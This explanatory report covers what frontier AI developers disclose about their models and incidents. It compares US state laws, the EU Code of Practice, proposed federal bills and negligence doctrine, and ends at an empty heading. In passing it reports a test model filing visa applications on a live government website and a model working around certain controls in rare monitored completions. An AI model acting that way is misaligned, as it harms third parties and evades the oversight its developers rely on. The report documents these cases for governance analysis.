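# What Frontier AI Developers Should Disclose About Models and Incidents

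## What do frontier AI developers disclose, and who uses it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. When they release a model, they usually publish a document describing what it can do, how they tested it, which dangers they found and what they did about them. They also publish general risk policies, share some information with governments in confidence, and sometimes report incidents in which a model misbehaved. Most of this began voluntarily, but laws in the European Union and several American states now require part of it.

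### The main documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model so that outsiders can judge the model. Some developers use an older name, model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) opens with a statement that such cards provide "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. Google DeepMind puts the fuller results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards.

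A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, and it commits the developer in advance to certain tests and safeguards. A core part of this work, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is to identify the levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further safeguards. Google has issued four versions since May 2024. Readers can compare a system card with the framework to see whether the company did what it promised, provided the promise was specific enough to check. Some frameworks now also serve as legal compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers both the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.

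Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, give a confidential Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The report is meant to let officials check the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to justify that conclusion in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

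The same chapter lists what an incident report should contain: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and a root-cause analysis. Such a report can help an authority contain an ongoing harm and help the industry avoid a repeat. These aims call for different designs, because containing a harm requires speed while preventing a repeat requires a long investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, therefore lists the policy goal as a separate design choice, alongside who files reports, who receives them and what happens afterwards.

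### From model card to system card

Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) after a series of failures in commercial systems. Face-detection software, for example, worked badly on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after companies had put it into use. The researchers proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. It had nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations, and its main requirement was that developers break down test results by group, such as age, sex and skin type. The paper includes example cards for a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments.

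Mitchell and colleagues gave companies considerable discretion over what to disclose. They accepted that details of training data might be impossible to provide and wrote that a model card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

The term "system card" came into use in 2022, when Meta argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture because products usually combine several models with other software. Meta's cards explained to ordinary users how such a product worked. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 of them, covering, for example, the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI then used the name for a report on the dangers and safeguards of a single powerful model, and the term has kept that meaning. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, an overview on a University of Göttingen website, credits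 vendor reports such as OpenAI's card for GPT-4 with making the term popular.

Developers use the same name for these documents but follow no common standard. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, observed in *AI System Disclosures* that developers often cited the 2018 paper as their template but produced documents of very different depth. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for LLaMA, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method.

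Since then the cards have grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, runs to 319 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September and is over 200 pages long. It reports tests in seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in the company's own policy, cyber abilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), the model's possible welfare, and general capability. The cards are longer partly because the models have more uses. A smile detector has only one, so its makers could state on a page where it failed, but a page is too short to do that for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and carries out tasks on the internet.

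Developers also keep revising the cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September with a seven-point safety overview and a section on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of the model. By the end of the month, OpenAI had changed it on three days. One change corrected health-test results that a faulty set-up had distorted, and others added appendices on further products.

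Governments first sought disclosure through pledges. In 2023 several leading developers pledged to the White House to report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported that Google made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 but later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson described the card as "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Because the pledges were voluntary, the delay broke no law. The AI Act and SB 53 have since imposed legal duties covering some of the same documents. According to Brookings, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases or modifies a frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report.

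### The users and their decisions

A disclosure is useful when it helps someone make a decision. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that developers should plan a disclosure by first asking whom it is for and which decisions it should inform. (Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations.) Their example is Anthropic's periodic report on the misuse of its models, which the company writes for governments, security teams and rival developers. Six other users matter for the documents above, and their needs overlap less than one might expect.

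A regulator has to decide whether to accept a developer's case that a model is safe enough or demand more. For example, if a developer reports that a model has new cyber or biological abilities, national security experts in government might propose further tests (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

Outside evaluators, such as academic groups and testing organisations, have to decide which of a developer's results to trust and which to test again. A score alone doesn't help them much. They also need to know how the developer ran the test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and what the raw outputs looked like.

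A business that builds on the model decides whether to adopt it and what checks to add. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, consider the list of known weaknesses the most actionable part of a card, because a business can respond to a weakness by adding a technical barrier or a human reviewer. The EU Code treats these businesses as a separate audience. Under its transparency chapter, which ETO reproduces, developers keep documentation for companies that integrate their models.

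A third party whose systems a model has entered or damaged must decide what to shut down, what to repair and whom to warn. The US State Department faced a mild version of this problem in 2026, after a model under test at Anthropic filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A third party in this position could not learn from a 200-page system card which of its records to check.

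Investors judge whether a share's price allows for the risk of lawsuits, fines or a delayed release. Until recently, only a few private funds made this judgment, but in October 2026 Anthropic filed for a public offering of its shares.

Members of the public decide whether to use a model and for what. Models also affect people who never made that choice, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with one. Mitchell and colleagues hoped these people could use a model card to pursue remedies. Long cards suit neither group well. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that such documents were "incredibly important" but failed to serve users and affected people. NTIA suggested publishing the same information at several levels of detail.

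### Why the developer knows more

All six depend on the developer, because it holds most of the evidence. Kolt and colleagues call this an "information deficit between industry and government", and it is wider still for others outside the industry. The deficit grows over the life of a model. The developer chooses the training data and methods, and can keep both secret. During testing it works with versions that most outsiders never use, including one without safeguards that Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card in-house, though it also engaged external testers such as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. When its staff use a model internally, the developer can search the logs. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around certain controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. An outsider who tried the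 model a few hundred times would probably never see this behaviour.

If a card doesn't cover a topic, an outside reader can't tell whether the developer left it out or never studied it. NTIA described this as the problem of telling "obfuscation from unknowns".

The developer's information advantage is smaller for what a model has done to others than for what the model is and can do, because once a model acts in the world, other people hold part of the evidence. A breached company, for example, may understand the damage to its own systems better than the developer does. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the recent incidents were brought to public notice by independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as AI firms. Signatories to the EU Code also agree to look for serious incidents in police reports, news coverage and social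 media, which would be unnecessary if their own logs were enough.

### Three channels

Developers can disclose to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an affected party. They publish system cards and safety frameworks, which anyone can use to compare developers, cite their promises and spot errors. Rivals and attackers can read these documents too, so developers have a reason to leave out trade secrets and a good reason to leave out details that would help someone misuse the model.

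Confidential disclosure removes much of that difficulty. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. SB 53 combines public and confidential disclosure, according to the bill text on the law firm Sidley's website. Large developers publish their safety frameworks and send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of risk assessments on the internal use of their models. Kolt and colleagues would tell only governments about current and upcoming training runs, but would also share safety test results and incidents with independent experts and with other developers that contribute reports of their own. When disclosure is confidential, everyone else must rely on the recipient. Kolt and colleagues therefore want the receiving agency to have secure systems, technical competence, the authority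 to act and independence, and they admit that governments have not yet developed this combination.

An affected party needs more specific information, and sooner: what the model did on its systems, when, and whether it has stopped. A confidential filing may never reach that party, and a public report may come too late. Kolt and colleagues' scheme does not include affected parties as a separate recipient. After an incident, companies largely decide for themselves "how, when, and what to report" (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). One incident can call for a confidential filing, a public report, and a notice to the affected party, each with different contents. The affected party may need exact times and account names that would be useless to the public and sometimes dangerous to publish.

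### Two benchmarks for adequacy

Whatever the channel, someone has to judge whether a developer has disclosed enough, and there are two ways of setting the bar.

Under the peer-practice benchmark, a disclosure is adequate if it matches what comparable developers disclose. To apply it to a system card, a reader compares the card with other frontier developers' current cards and looks for information that they include and it omits.

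Under the needs-based benchmark, a disclosure is adequate if it gives regulators and other outsiders the information they need to make their decisions. To apply the benchmark, an assessor picks a decision, such as whether to demand further tests, identifies the information it depends on, and checks whether the developer has given that information to the person making the decision.

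## What must developers disclose about a model by law?

Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois share a core template. That template relies mostly on documents that developers publish, while the European Union relies mostly on a long confidential report to the regulator.

### California

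SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and its rules on model disclosure are in section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*. A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and as a large frontier developer if it also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

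A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

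These duties concern only "catastrophic risk", which the three states define in nearly the same words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

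Smaller frontier developers must disclose seven items in the transparency report due with each new or substantially modified model: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns safety tests. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

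SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, how hard it must try to bring out the model's abilities, or how much detail a summary needs. Suppose two large developers release models that are equally good at hacking. One has promised a series of tests by outside teams, and its system card gives each result. The other has promised a single in-house test, and its card has one paragraph reporting that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Both can comply. Because developers must follow their own frameworks, the law may even encourage vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

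SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule affects how accurate a summary is much more than how informative it is.

A model that a developer uses only internally doesn't require a transparency report, because "deploying" means making the model available to a third party. Instead, large developers send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the section that CounselStack reproduces exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. Because the summaries cover only the assessments a developer has done, Cal OES learns little about this risk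 from a developer that does few.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. They don't need prior approval, and the section doesn't require them to send the full version to the state. In practice, the larger weakness is that the law requires only summaries, so developers can leave out details without flagging a redaction. A document with few redactions may therefore still omit a great deal.

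### New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment brought the Act closer to SB 53, for example by defining large developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

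The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's ten framework topics, transparency report and redaction rules almost word for word, but it requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail". They also need the agreement of the regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

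Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but contains nothing about how a model behaves.

New York's most important addition is the office's power to make rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines they would serve safety and transparency. California's disclosure section gives Cal OES no such power. New York could therefore require more than SB 53 does without passing another law, once the office decides what information it needs.

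Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Under the enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and renew it annually, but they need not publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no later starting date, so in their 2027 reports large developers will apparently have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

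Illinois's Act also calls for the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then compare many models automatically if developers reported the same things in the same form, but the Act doesn't specify a common form. Its redaction rules match California's, except that independent auditors will have access to unredacted versions from 2028.

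### The European Union

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary, so the detailed requirements below are commitments by signatories. A developer that hasn't signed may meet the Act's more general duties in other ways.

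The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers to document every general-purpose model for the businesses that build on it. The most advanced models also fall under the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which concerns "systemic risk". This category is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and has no minimum number of deaths.

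A signatory's framework must define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. None of the three states requires such a forecast. The company sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally.

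The Model Report is much more demanding than an American transparency report. Besides the justification, random samples and six-month outlook described earlier, it contains:

- the model's architecture, training method and data in outline, and how people use it or will use it, including to develop other models;
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything);
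- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and tried to bring out the model's full ability;
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and the safeguards' known limitations;
- the access that internal and outside evaluators had, along with any available reports from the outsiders.

The developer must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect the wider risk landscape. One of the Code's examples is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to read, which could make monitoring that reasoning less effective.

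The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still supply an interim version with its justification for release. Developers update the report when something materially undermines that justification, and otherwise at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. As under the state laws, a model that never reaches the market doesn't need its own Model Report, although the Code's framework and continuous risk assessment also cover models in development and internal use.

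The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the Code doesn't require them to describe what they removed. An outside researcher may therefore learn more from a document published under California's law than from one published under the Code. Regulators get more under the Code, because the AI Office receives the detailed evidence and can ask for more samples, while Cal OES receives no fuller version of the transparency report than the public does.

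### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | Public | Confidential or filed with a regulator | When due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; "large" ones have revenue over $500 million | Safety framework (large only); transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Internal-use risk summaries to Cal OES (large only) | Framework: since January 2026, with yearly review and material changes published within 30 days. Transparency report: by deployment. Internal-use summaries: every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
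| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same documents, with the framework "in detail" | Internal-use risk summaries; statement of ownership and contacts (both large only) | From January 2027. Same timing as California, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule for summaries. Ownership statement: every two years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same documents, with machine-readable risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries; statement of ownership and contacts (both large only) | Framework: from January 2028. Transparency report: by deployment. Internal-use summaries: every three months or on an agreed schedule. Ownership statement: yearly from January 2027 |
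| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary for systemic risk | Full framework and Model Report to the AI Office; further technical documentation on request | Framework: approved at least two weeks before release, then to the AI Office within five business days. Model Report: by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates at least every six months for top models, with exceptions |

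### Which benchmark does each law adopt?

SB 53 favours the peer-practice benchmark but doesn't make it binding. A framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but a developer could meet this requirement while adopting few of those practices. For transparency reports, developers are "encouraged, but not required" under the law to match or exceed industry best practices. Beyond the short list of mandatory items, a Californian developer is therefore mainly held to a standard it wrote itself.

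Illinois copied both provisions. New York kept the one on frameworks but left out the encouragement to match industry practice. Its legislature found that major developers already published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that disclosures had to be mandatory, standardised and objective. The duties in New York's law are hardly more standardised than California's, so whether the state achieves this aim will depend largely on how the new office uses its rulemaking power.

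The EU Code is much more specific, and most of its additional requirements depend on what the recipients need. Developers must supply random samples so that others can interpret the test results independently, and they must give the AI Office whatever it needs to understand material changes in systemic risk. A developer could therefore match its rivals' disclosures and still fall short.

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ways to assess and mitigate that risk. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and signatories commit to a state-of-the-art framework. If every developer used the same weak test, the test might count as best practice, but that alone wouldn't make it state of the art.

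The Code requires each developer to write its own criteria for acceptable risk and defend them to the AI Office, rather than setting one level for all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement yet of what the EU expects from frontier developers, and thought it might shape norms elsewhere. If it does, peer practice and regulators' needs could move closer together, because developers that prepare this material for Brussels could give it to other governments with little extra work.

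### Federal proposals

Congress hasn't replaced the state laws with a federal standard. The most detailed proposal on model disclosure is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), which Representative Don Beyer introduced on 26 March. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, and LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) lists no later action.

The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission a year to write disclosure rules. The rules would apply to models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models that perform well at tasks posing significant risks, for example to security or civil rights. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Developers would have to describe their training data, computing power, known limitations and procedures for monitoring incidents. They would also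 have to report test performance, including how the model handles risky questions in areas such as health, elections, lending and hiring. Ordinary users and affected people make decisions in these areas, which SB 53 largely omits.

H.R. 8094 is also stricter on redaction. Developers could withhold information to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but the bill doesn't list trade secrets as a ground. This would matter for training data, which companies often treat as proprietary. But the bill asks only for a summary of the data's sources and a "broad description" of its size and composition, so developers might not have to reveal much that they consider secret.

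Beyer's bill has no clause overriding state law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that industry wants one federal rule instead of several state ones, and that the White House had released a framework for overriding state AI laws shortly before Beyer introduced the bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took up that idea in the "Great American AI Act". They released a draft for comment on 4 June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and would block some state laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national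 standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Accounts differ on which laws the draft would block. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it wouldn't override a group of state laws that included SB 315. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's preemption clause as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which fits SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Forum's reading seems more likely to be right. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as a bill, which covers transparency reports and independent audits for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

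In September, Senate negotiators were considering a broader draft plan that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The November midterm elections didn't settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

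## Should disclosure be judged by what other developers do or by what outsiders need?

SB 53 lets each developer decide how detailed its risk summaries are, and the EU Code has signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Critics who call a disclosure too thin therefore need a standard to compare it with. Other developers' disclosures are the easier standard to use, since anyone can read the public ones. Outsiders' needs are harder to establish, but they don't depend on how much the industry chooses to disclose.

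### The case for peer practice

If one developer discloses something, others probably can too. If a company has published how long outside testers had with its model, a rival can hardly argue that doing so is impossible or ruinous. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts frequently admit evidence of industry custom to show which precautions are feasible. Even people who start from outsiders' needs use this argument. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to report how the models they use internally score on tests of AI research and software engineering. They expect some developers to call this a burden, and reply in part that developers already report such scores when they release a model.

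Peer practice also changes quickly. Developers can copy a useful new section from a rival's card at their next release, while a legislature may need years to add an item to a statute. Speed matters because tests become less useful as models improve. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks by name, but add in a footnote that both may soon be too easy for the best models to be informative, so a law that named them could quickly become outdated.

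A common standard also makes competition fairer. Without one, a developer that alone admits a weakness faces bad headlines and perhaps lawsuits, while rivals with the same weakness face neither. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended the bill on the grounds that it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

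Finally, the standard can rise as developers compete to look responsible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened, predicts a "race to the top" once companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them, because any company that falls short will stand out. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to improve their internal practices to appear "best in class". Kolt and colleagues think outside scrutiny would push less cautious developers to adopt the best practices of others.

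The California experts' own evidence gives these predictions limited support. They cite an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024, a year after the White House pledges. The developers averaged 31% on disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% on disclosing the effects of their models after release. The race the experts describe also depends on verification, which was scarce in 2024, so the scores don't refute the predictions, but they do suggest that reputation alone wasn't enough to make developers transparent.

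### Where peer practice falls short

A standard based on what other developers disclose can never require information that none of them discloses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing doubt. A smoker in the 1950s who compared one company's statements with its competitors' would not have noticed that this research was missing.

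Competition can close such gaps, as defenders of peer practice can reply, because sooner or later some developer gains by disclosing first. Anthropic, for example, volunteered that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from using its Mythos Preview model. That figure is also good advertising for the model. Competition is much less likely to reveal facts that would embarrass every developer, such as how rarely a human checks the changes that models make to training code.

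Another objection is that very few companies set the norm, and they are the same ones it is supposed to judge. A custom among thousands of doctors changes slowly, but one new general counsel could change what is typical among five developers. The small number also helps, because outsiders can read every card and see who leads. A good example can spread through the industry in a few months, but so can a bad one. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns of a "contagion effect", in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentives to take care.

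A rule could stop the norm from falling by making an item permanently compulsory once most developers have disclosed it. This would prevent developers from abandoning a disclosure together, but it would also preserve items that have stopped being useful. Worse, developers would hesitate to try a new kind of disclosure if they could never withdraw it. A softer version would let a developer drop an item if it publicly explained why.

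The strength of a peer-based standard also depends on which peers it uses. Under a median-peer rule, a developer must disclose only what most comparable developers disclose. Under a best-peer rule, it must match the most forthcoming of them. The best-peer rule is much more demanding and harder to weaken, since a single candid developer can maintain the standard.

This standard also has problems. If "best" means the best disclosure on each item, it becomes a composite that no developer has met. Meeting all of it may not be feasible, even though developers have shown that each item is. The comparison must also be between similar models. A developer whose model is exceptionally good at hacking should publish more about hacking than one whose model is poor at it, and the second developer isn't hiding anything by writing less.

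### The case for judging by need

Under the needs-based benchmark, developers should disclose information if it could change a decision that the recipient must make. Charnock and colleagues ask, for instance, what proportion of the changes to a developer's training pipeline a human expert reviews. A regulator deciding whether to press for tighter controls on internal deployment might leave the developer alone if experts review nearly every change, but would probably ask for more safeguards if they review hardly any. The proportion is therefore relevant to the regulator's decision even if no company has ever published it.

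Judging disclosure by what outsiders need also gives developers a reason to leave information out, which peer practice doesn't. If every possible answer to a question would lead the recipient to the same decision, the developer doesn't need to answer it.

A test based on what outsiders need is vague. Almost any fact about a model could change somebody's decision, and a developer can't comply with a duty it can't interpret. The practical remedy is to turn the test into a list of disclosures in advance. Charnock and colleagues do this for internal deployment with 15 example disclosures, covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A list will become outdated, so someone has to keep applying the underlying test to revise it.

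Disclosure has more serious drawbacks than paperwork. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that revealing how a developer divides its computing power also reveals its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automated research. They propose that developers publish only summaries, give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties, and report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads, but this does little to weaken their proposal, because a competent regulator probably needs any information that would alarm it.

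Recipients may also ask for everything, since asking takes little effort and they may be blamed for a danger they missed. A regulator with a small staff could then receive more documents than it can read. One safeguard would be to make recipients name the decision they face and say how different answers would affect it. This requirement would suit regulators better than journalists or academics, who often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. A rule tied too closely to known decisions would therefore exclude some of the most useful readers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms.

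The hardest remaining problem is who decides what outsiders need. Developers know what information exists but have an interest in defining the need narrowly, while regulators know their own decisions but can't ask about a danger they have never heard of. Kolt and colleagues would have independent experts advise governments on which categories of information developers should report. That helps, although the developer will still make the first judgment about any new or unexpected finding. If that judgment is also final, the needs-based benchmark becomes little more than self-assessment.

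### An example with five developers

In a hypothetical group of five developers with similar models, all five disclose their model's score on an old coding test that every new model passes. Three disclose how much time and access outside evaluators had. None discloses the proportion of training-code changes that a human expert reviews.

| Item | Disclosed by | Median-peer rule | Median-peer rule after two developers drop B | Best-peer rule | Needs-based rule |
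|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score on an outdated test | 5 of 5 | Required | Required | Required | Probably not required |
| B: outside evaluators' time and access | 3 of 5 | Required | Not required (now 1 of 5) | Required, even at 1 of 5 | Required if readers must decide how far to trust the evaluation |
| C: human review of training changes | 0 of 5 | Never required | Never required | Never required | Required, perhaps only for the regulator |

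The median-peer rule requires disclosure of A and B but never C. If one developer stopped disclosing B, only two of the five would still disclose it, and the rule would no longer require it, even though evaluators' access would matter as much as before.

A strictly enforced median-peer rule would hold up better than this suggests. The two developers that had not disclosed B would have to start, and no developer could stop without breaking the rule. The slide toward less disclosure is a danger mainly when the benchmark is informal, as when critics and journalists compare system cards. But even an enforced rule would not require developers to disclose C, because there is no existing practice of disclosing it.

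The needs-based rule can also go wrong. If the regulator has no power over internal deployment and nobody else would act on C, it may fail the test too. A might pass if some customers still use the old score to choose between cheap models. The results depend on correctly identifying the decisions outsiders would use each item to make, which takes more work than counting how many developers' cards include it.

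### How negligence law treats custom

Courts have faced this choice before. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held their owner liable even though most tug companies didn't supply radios either.

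In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Lawyers usually cite the case for this rejection of custom, but the facts in Whitney's abridged version of the opinion allowed a narrower ruling. One company had equipped its tugs with radios, and Hand reasoned that where "some had them, some did not", the court could at least say that those with radios were right. A best-peer rule would have produced the same result. Only Hand's broader remarks would cover item C.

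Later courts have given custom some weight without treating it as decisive. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported technology cases and found that complying with a standard almost never wins the case for the defendant, and that failing to comply is rarely enough alone to lose it. They describe custom as "a floor of knowledge, not as a ceiling of obligation". According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts generally treat departures from safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that discloses less than its peers should therefore expect this to count against it in court, but matching them may not protect it.

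The comparison with AI is weaker in three places. Hand knew which storm had come and which forecast would have helped, while a regulator usually has to judge a disclosure before any harm has occurred. Tug owners could also look to the practices of a fairly settled trade, whereas Hurwitz and Lu place AI in a "pre-standard" phase without stable norms, and OpenAI has said that no clear reporting standard exists. The wider software industry offers little guidance, since Lawfare points out that long efforts to define "reasonable" development have ended in sharp disagreement.

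Most importantly, unlike a tug's radio, a candid risk report can create evidence against the company that produces it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues on The ALI Adviser that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Negligence law may therefore help define what developers ought to disclose while also giving them a reason not to look for risks.

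### How medicine moved from the doctor to the patient

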